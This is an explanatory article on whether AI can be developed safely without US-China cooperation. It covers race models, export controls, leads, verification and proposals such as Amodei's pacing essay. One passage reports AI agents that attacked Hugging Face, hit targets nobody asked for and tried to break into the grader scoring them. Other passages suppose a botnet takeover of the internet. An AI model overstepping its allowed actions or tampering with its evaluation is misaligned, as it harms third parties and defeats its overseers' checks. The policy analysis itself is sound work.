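# Whether AI can be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China

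## What the question means

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about whether it can be developed safely without cooperation between the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build the most capable systems. Some think safety depends on the two governments acting together, because a dangerous system can do harm far from where it was trained. Others think each country can keep itself safe with good rules, careful engineering and a technical lead over its rival.

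The argument intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down, and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Both remarks appear in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A person could agree with both, although they seem to conflict, because Amodei was describing what a worldwide slowdown would require, while Sacks was describing whether the United States could rely on an agreement with China. In much of the public argument, people are likewise answering different questions.

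### Frontier AI and the two countries

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which excludes programs that only play chess or read X-rays. Frontier systems write software, answer scientific questions and, when set up as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. As the technology improves, this year's frontier system may be an ordinary one next year.

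Many countries use or regulate AI, but the most advanced systems are developed in the United States and China. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the world's AI advances to the two countries together, and note that systems from one country can affect the rest of the world. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American and Chinese companies are far ahead of all others in frontier models.

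"Lead" here means the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. The American lead over China in models looks short. Seth Center, who headed the American delegation at AI talks with China in 2024, said Chinese companies were "only a few months behind" in an interview for WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). The gap in computing power is much wider. China has one-seventh of America's, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. American export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology to another country (here mainly advanced AI chips), help to keep that gap wide.

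Companies in the two countries also release their models differently, which affects what "safe" can mean. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese firms promote cheaper open-weight models worldwide. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model themselves.

### What counts as safe

In the narrowest sense, a country's own AI systems are safe if they do what their operators intend and do not fail in dangerous ways. The failure that worries people most is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. A small example occurred in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that went after targets nobody had asked it to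 attack and tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring its performance. China had no part in this failure, and tighter containment, American rules or outside inspectors might have prevented it.

A country could therefore achieve safety in this first sense, domestic safety, on its own if the engineering problem can be solved. It is less clear whether it would, because race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a competitor will get ahead, also affects purely domestic rules. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, as saying that the United States "will lose the race to China" if Congress rushes AI regulations into law.

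Safety from misuse means that people cannot use AI to cause mass harm, for instance through biological weapons or attacks on power grids. A system that perfectly obeys its user is not safe in this sense, because the user may want to design a pathogen. A government can make its own companies screen their customers and refuse dangerous requests without another country's agreement, but it cannot impose those rules on foreign companies, and a customer whom one company refuses can try another. In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) judges that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's and likely carry many of the same risks, including use by terrorists. No American rule can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, has raised a similar concern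 about American models, warning in September 2026 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's could threaten China's critical infrastructure, the Associated Press reported.

Safety can also be global, meaning that the world avoids catastrophe from anyone's systems. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A hospital that lost its computers would suffer the same harm whichever country's laboratory lost control. Flawless engineering in one country does nothing by itself about a reckless project in the other. In a passage of his essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment is the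 work of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend). He offers little support for this forecast, as Bauschard complains, but the case for global safety doesn't depend on it.

One country acting alone might therefore be unable to achieve global safety. It could still seek it through better defences, threats of retaliation, or a lead so long that the rival's systems never become the dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether these would work.

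Chinese officials often have something else in mind. By Chan's account, they worry more about political and social risks: deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or make their users dependent, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Any government would recognise some of this as consumer protection, but the political censorship fits none of the three meanings. Two delegations could therefore agree on "AI safety" while picturing different dangers.

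Surveys are similarly vague. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) asked students at two Beijing universities whether AI "will be developed safely" without cooperation between China and the United States, and left each student to decide what "safely" meant.

### What counts as cooperation

"Cooperation" stretches at least as far. When Trump announced in November 2026 that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and the phrase could cover almost anything below. In rough order of how much they demand of the two governments, the forms are these:

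1. Talks, in which officials meet and compare their views of the risks. The two governments held a round in Geneva in 2024. Center, speaking to WVIA, remembers the Chinese delegation as courteous and professional, and as having played "for geopolitical advantage".
2. An incident channel, which is a direct line by which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. The White House announced one in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would call for its use.
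3. Shared testing methods, so that evaluators in both countries measure a dangerous capability in the same way and can make sense of each other's results. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model, lists shared terminology and measurement among the aims of a permanent dialogue.
4. Common standards, under which companies in both countries meet the same safety requirements.
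5. Agreed limits, under which both governments promise not to build or do something. Amodei has talked of the two countries eventually putting "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress".
6. Limits with verification. Verification is the means by which each party checks that the other keeps an agreement. Anthropic's own description of a meaningful pause, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, has laboratories in multiple countries stopping under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped.

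Common standards may be more achievable than they sound. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate agreement on several matters, including how open AI systems should be with users and how reliable they should be. Agreement between documents is much weaker than a standard that binds companies. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since rescinded one of the main American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI.

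The order of the list is only rough, because a vague promise commits a government to less than a serious exchange of test methods does. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is an agreed limit, which is fifth on the list. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains it, so there is no text to check either army's conduct against.

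The largest step on the list is from a promise to a promise that the other side can check, and it is where people argue about trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a pact of shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that the pact needs no trust because each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, doubts that anyone can supply that confidence yet. He told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that if Trump told Xi to stop, the United States would lack the technology to confirm that China had stopped.

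### Necessary, sufficient, helpful, attainable

People who agree on what "safe" and "cooperation" mean can still disagree about how the two are related. If cooperation is necessary, AI will not be safe without it. If it is sufficient, AI will be safe once the two countries cooperate, whatever else goes wrong. A person who calls cooperation helpful claims only that it improves the odds of safety, and that other things might work as well. Whether cooperation is attainable is a separate question about the governments rather than the technology. It depends on whether Washington and Beijing could reach an agreement and would keep it.

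Ordinary phrasing often leaves unclear whether cooperation is necessary or only helpful. Siddiqui and colleagues call cooperation between the two countries "crucial" for effective global governance of AI, which could mean either. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation, which does not have to mean an absolute need. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* comes closer to claiming necessity. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies.

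Opponents of cooperation also blur the question. David Sacks's complaint about trust and verification is an argument that cooperation is unattainable, and it doesn't address whether safety requires it. If cooperation is both necessary and unattainable, AI will not be safe, which may be why few people hold both views. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) instead disputes whether cooperation would help, on the grounds that limits would do harm. But its target is arms control, and a reader could accept its case and still want an incident channel.

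Amodei treats these claims separately. He thinks a worldwide slowdown requires China, and he expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies avoid, so he comes close to calling cooperation necessary for global safety. He does not think it is sufficient, because the time gained from a slowdown helps only if developers use it to make their systems safer. On whether cooperation is attainable, he told CBS that agreeing on a speed limit with China would likely be very difficult, and in his essay he asks for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

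Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares the fear of losing control but disagrees with Amodei on that last point. "I don't think this is hard," he said of a deal between Trump and Xi, in remarks reported by Hindustan Times. "This is like a one-page document." The two men may disagree less than they seem to. A one-page document could set out a shared principle or a promised limit, but it would have very little room for the inspections that would let each government check on the other. A claim that cooperation is easy or necessary means little unless the speaker specifies the form of cooperation and the kind of safety.

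### The main views

The cooperation view is that AI will not be safe unless the United States and China coordinate. Its supporters mostly mean global safety, and they disagree about how demanding the coordination has to be.

On the unilateral view, one country can ensure AI is safe through its own rules, engineering and technical lead. Bessent expressed a version of this view in November 2026, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

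The limited-cooperation view is that narrow contacts, deterrence or parallel national rules are enough to make AI development safe without a joint limit on it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, leans toward this view. She told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, and that Trump and Xi need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

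## The case that safety requires cooperation

The argument for the cooperation view has four steps:

1. A serious AI catastrophe would cross borders, so each country can suffer from the other's mistakes.
2. A country that takes a risk with AI bears only part of the cost if things go wrong, so it takes more risk than is good for the world.
3. Fear of losing to the other country makes it cut safety work further.
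4. Neither country will therefore hold back far enough unless it expects the other to hold back as well.

The claim about borders is the easiest to defend. The claims about how rivals behave are more doubtful.

### Harm that crosses borders

A foreign AI system could harm a country directly or by disrupting trade. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that shut down large parts of China's manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic. The American government would therefore want to prevent such an attack even if it cared only about Americans.

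Bill Bishop bases his proposal for a permanent dialogue on the same idea. He thinks neither country can fully protect itself alone from dangers such as accidental nuclear escalation, biological catastrophe and unstable financial markets. He also includes job losses, but the case there is weaker because each government can support its own unemployed workers without the other's cooperation.

An invented example shows how much each country's safety could depend on the other. Suppose that one country has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe in any year, the other has a 10% chance, and the two chances are independent. The chance of a catastrophe in any year is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. If the safer country eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to 10%, but if both countries reduce their risk to 1%, it falls to about 2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe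 is about 72% if nothing changes, 65% if only the safer country eliminates its risk, and 18% if both reach 1%.

With these numbers, the safer country would reduce the joint risk slightly more by persuading the other to cut its risk from 10% to 8% than by making its own laboratories perfectly safe. The joint risk would be 9.8% in the first case and 10% in the second.

But the example depends heavily on which country is the dangerous one. A country that contributes the 10% can do most of the risk reduction at home, and it isn't obvious which country that is. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The example also leaves out any effect of one country's safety work on the other's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part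 2* (2026), Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. If so, one country's research could lower the risk from both countries without any agreement.

### Why neither country slows down alone

David Sacks has argued that liability already gives AI companies a reason to prevent misaligned behaviour, and two chief executives added that customers abandon agents that misbehave. Aditya Sinha replies in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, not the company's customers, so customers' choices don't account for the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Sinha accepts that liability is the right remedy, but it works only after the damage is done, and nobody could pay compensation for a large enough catastrophe.

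Governments have the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, including $3 trillion in the United States, and that a $50 billion safety programme would make it one percentage point less likely. The programme would prevent $100 billion in expected losses worldwide but only $30 billion in the United States, so a government that counts only American losses will reject it.

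This reasoning gets weaker as the catastrophe gets worse. An AI disaster that killed everyone would destroy every country, so even a purely selfish government would want to avoid it. Race pressure might still lead such a government to take the risk. Even Amodei, who wanted some AI legislation, told the China-focused newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2025 that opponents of legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn of China jumping ahead.

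Chinese companies feel a similar pressure, and Chan says they are trying to move faster in the hope of narrowing the gap with American models. The blog Continuations describes AI companies' position as a coordination problem in which "everyone comes out ahead if all slow down together" but none can risk going first. Its case is partly that businesses are years from absorbing what current models can do, so racing brings smaller and smaller returns while its costs grow. If that is right, companies also have a reason to slow down on their own, which makes the coordination problem a little less severe than the blog claims.

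Companies do sometimes hold back alone. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that competitors copy responsible practices when job candidates start asking for them, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own sacrifices, and Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

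### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known mathematical version of the argument. It models how careful competing teams would be if each wanted to build the first powerful AI.

Their model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

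A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The teams in this model suffer fully from any disaster they cause, but still cut corners because they also dislike losing.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. All the teams then pick the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

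- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

Each team stops cutting safety when the benefit of cutting further equals the harm. Solving se/µ = 1/n gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

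Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses more safety the more capable it is, because a weak team can win only by taking more risk. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. It takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to try to win by taking fewer.

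| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, smaller µ | Chance of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

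The next table illustrates these results by starting from two teams with maximum enmity (n = 2, e = 1, µ = 1.5) and changing one number at a time. The percentages are the chance of disaster under the formulas above, not estimates of the real danger.

| What each team knows | Starting case | Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | Five teams (n = 5) | Capability counts for more (µ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
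| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% | 15% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 30% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and add that teams on better terms could agree to take more precautions than each would choose on its own. The race is also safer when winning depends more on capability, because a team then gains very little by skimping on precautions.

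More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors. It's also unclear whether to count countries or companies as teams. Treating the United States and China as two teams ignores the race among companies within each country, which a deal between the governments might not affect.

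Surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the risk. In the starting case, the risk doubles from 25% to 50% when each team learns its own capability. A team that doesn't know its capability takes moderate precautions, but one that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Public knowledge isn't always more dangerous than private knowledge, though. With half the enmity between teams, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 30% when all capabilities are public.

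This result is a better argument against swapping test scores while agreeing on nothing else than against cooperation in general. Governments that cooperate do share information, but the information in the model is about capability. The teams cannot inspect each other's precautions or make binding promises, which a safety agreement would try to make possible. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret makes trust harder to build.

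The formula for the leader also gives some support to the unilateral view, because a leader whose lead Δ is at least as large as e can take every precaution and still win.

### Unequal competitors and races without a single winner

Every team in the model starts with the same prospects, because their capabilities are drawn at random from the same range. The United States and China may not have equal prospects. The essay *America First* says that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down unilaterally. It points out that the need for coordination depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

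If China could not catch up, the United States could be careful without being overtaken, which is a good objection to the claim that neither country can hold back alone. But American caution would not make China careful, and Chinese developers could still reach dangerous systems later by the route the Americans had avoided. A unilateral slowdown would then help to the extent that Americans used the time to find defences, or safety methods that Chinese developers would also want to use.

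*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two unequal states that each choose whether to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. The paper simplifies the race to two states on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated.

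Sinha describes four patterns that such a race can produce. They depend on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty over whether the prize exists at all:

- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

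Cooperation matters more in some of the four cases than in others. In Safe Harmony, both states would pause without an agreement. In Trust, an assurance may be enough, because once both have paused, neither wants to resume racing. In Preemption, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise without penalties would not last. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest where both countries fear a catastrophe but neither is sure the other will pause.

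Sinha thinks Amodei has Subversion in mind, because Amodei expects China to keep going while America slows down, and he wants export controls to prevent China from catching up. According to The New Indian Express, however, Subversion ends in the model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls. If the real world works the same way, showing Chinese leaders evidence of danger would do more than restricting their hardware. Those leaders may need a lot of persuading, since Chan says Chinese companies, and apparently policymakers too, think runaway self-improvement is a long way off.

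Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first team to finish ends the race. That could be true of a system powerful enough to control the world, but it fits cyberattacks and engineered diseases poorly, because several countries' systems could each cause a disaster. In the starting case, where teams have no information, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25% because only the winner's AI matters. If both teams build their AI and a failure of either is catastrophic, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or about 44%. Without a single winner, however, teams would have less to lose by coming second, so they would probably choose a safety level above 0.75.

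One reader in a discussion headed *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong thought that developers would have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to be effective in the real world. To that extent, safety doesn't slow a team down, and the race is less dangerous than the model implies. This is a fair point about unreliable products, but it is less reassuring about a system that works well until it does something catastrophic.

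### How much cooperation its supporters want

People who think cooperation is necessary want very different amounts of it. MacCarthy and Schonander want only government talks that lay the groundwork for a common understanding of AI's risks and possible countermeasures, without negotiating specific outcomes.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, have produced more demanding proposals. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. The Beijing participants recommended "red lines" prohibiting systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

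In Venice, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). People benefit from a public good whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. The statement urged states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the work, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists write that "states will need to go further" in the long run.

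*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Their signatures show that eminent scientists from both sides can agree on specific prohibitions. They are weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because the scientists aren't responsible for military budgets or economic growth.

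Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He would like "an extra year or two" for work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

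Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sinha reports that Amodei divides this last step into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei cites SALT, the Cold War negotiations that capped American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, though it is far from clear that anyone could measure AI progress the way negotiators counted missiles.

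Only the last step needs China's cooperation, but Bauschard notes that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the lead were six months and the safety work took eighteen, the United States would need an agreement with China to gain the other twelve months, unless it could lengthen its lead.

In November, Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also rejected a complete stop to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

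The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, no matter who built it. It wants an international agreement, centred on the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building it. If MIRI is right about the danger, cooperation is necessary, because one country's restraint would not protect anyone if the other built superintelligence. People who think careful developers can control superintelligence have much less reason to accept such a demanding treaty.

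Chinese officials and state media also link safety to cooperation. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on November 19th, Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, Global Times (2026) reported. He did not say that safety was impossible without cooperation. The state-backed Global Times had come closer to that claim in a September editorial on Amodei's essay, which argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control, as well as the costs of trial and error (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

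The editorial had a reasonable argument, since researchers who cannot share their failures may have to repeat them, but it was mainly about power. It called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and shutting China out of global governance. A freelance policy adviser made a milder complaint in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He or she thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and cited a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. In the race model's terms, such language raises e.

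In the Chinese version of the argument, cooperation includes access to technology, while Amodei wants joint restraint that keeps China behind. These aims conflict in practice. Three days before Xi spoke in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Peter Salib doubts that China would accept a slowdown on Amodei's terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Beijing will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

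## The case that one country can make AI safe on its own

In the invented example of two countries with yearly risks of 2% and 10%, the safer country could do little alone because the other could already cause a catastrophe. If the other country is instead too far behind to build anything dangerous, its risk is close to zero and the joint risk is about 2%. The leader can then halve the joint risk by halving its own, without any foreign government's agreement. This lasts only until the follower catches up. If the follower then has a 10% risk, the joint risk rises to 10.9%, even if the leader has cut its own to 1%.

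Some supporters of the unilateral view rely on that interval, and want to lengthen it and use it well. Others think that engineering and domestic law can remove most of the risk whatever China does, that China would cheat on any agreement, or that China will regulate AI for its own reasons. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and some of them are in tension.

### Spending a lead on safety

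Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of the argument that a lead over rivals would give developers time to make AI safe, in the 2024 *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and compares a lead of one to three years to the technological advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. He also expects a dangerous "intelligence explosion" of very fast recursive self-improvement on the way. Developers might need to stop for six months during it to make sure they can control what they are building, or move a large part of their computing power to alignment research. They could do so without being overtaken only if no rival is close behind. Aschenbrenner describes using the lead this way as being able to "cash in" parts of it.

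Aschenbrenner compares a country that leads by two years with one that leads by two months. After a six-month delay, the first would still be eighteen months ahead, while the second would be four months behind. He thinks a country with only a two-month lead would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without slowing down.

Aschenbrenner's plan does include a deal with China, but only once the United States is clearly going to win the race. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. He cites the precedent of nuclear power, where the United States, backed by its military strength, offered help with civilian uses in exchange for nonproliferation. He therefore claims only that one country can get through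 the worst years alone and then negotiate from a position of strength. China might not wait for that offer, and he admits that a country about to lose for good would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centres first.

The argument had new supporters by 2026. In an essay, Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump agrees with him about stopping China from catching up, even if he dislikes the rest of the essay. But Amodei wants to use some of the lead to slow AI development, while Trump wants to keep all of it.

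A lead gives developers extra time for safety work only if they slow down to use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. A government that applied this rule to all frontier AI would never slow down, so Aschenbrenner's argument would not support its policy.

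The American lead may also be too short to allow much delay. David Sacks put it at six to nine months in June 2026, as reported by Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. On his figures, a six-month delay would use up between two-thirds of the lead and all of it, and the lead is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei would like. Theft could also end the lead early. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms or a finished model. He therefore sees securing the laboratories as part of the safety plan.

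The United States might be able to slow down without losing much of its lead if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, because there would then be less to copy. American officials and developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, NDTV reports. In The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), a scholar of international relations and technology argues more broadly that slower American progress would also slow China's. If so, American law alone could set the pace in both countries. But an American slowdown would affect only the part of Chinese progress that comes from copying, and Chinese developers might do more of their own research if they no longer had better American models to copy.

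### Engineering and domestic law

Sacks doesn't think companies need a treaty, or even a new law, to be careful. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Sacks told AI companies that he would support them slowing down if their unreleased models scared them, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports his post and a similar view from Speaker Johnson, who says the people creating the models have "an obvious corporate responsibility" to make sure the models are safe.

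Sacks has a point about permission, since OpenAI didn't need Beijing's permission to contain its agents better. Most safety work doesn't need it either, such as testing a model before release, limiting what it can reach on a network, monitoring what it does, and switching it off if something goes wrong. If the danger comes mainly from a country's own laboratories, it would be odd to start with a treaty.

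Companies may not do enough of this work voluntarily. Sacks counts on liability, which has the limits Sinha described, and a company that slows down alone can lose customers to an American competitor as easily as to a Chinese one. Amodei wants domestic regulation for this reason. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, he wrote that the most effective way to slow the pace is to regulate every frontier company in the United States, because this "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His reasoning and Sacks's both lead to measures that need no foreign consent, although they disagree about whether the law should compel anyone.

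The scholar in The Conversation goes further than Amodei on one point by considering an unregulated American industry a greater threat to the United States than a surge in Chinese capabilities. Someone who believes this should want strict American rules even if China refuses to adopt any. The unilateral view is therefore compatible with heavy regulation, although its best-known supporters in American politics want very little regulation.

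### The argument from cheating

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China in AI, and both countries promise to stop development for a year. If China secretly continues at full speed, it will end the year three months ahead. The United States would have been safer without the agreement, at least if it fears a Chinese victory more than its own mistakes.

Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty is "fanciful" because a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its dangers will also understand what it would mean to come second. Each side would be tempted to restart in secret, which he calls "breakout", and would know that the other was tempted too.

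Aschenbrenner thinks AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one had cheated by building a few hundred more, it would have gained very little, because the other could still destroy it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, since the first country to build a handful could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner expects an AI agreement to be unstable in the same way, because he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is wrong, and a country that falls a few months behind can still defend itself and catch up, a country would gain much less by cheating and his argument is much weaker.

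It also depends on how quickly the honest country notices the cheating. In the example above, if the Americans discovered it after two months and started again, they would still have a seven-month lead. Whether anyone could detect a secret project that fast is a separate technical question.

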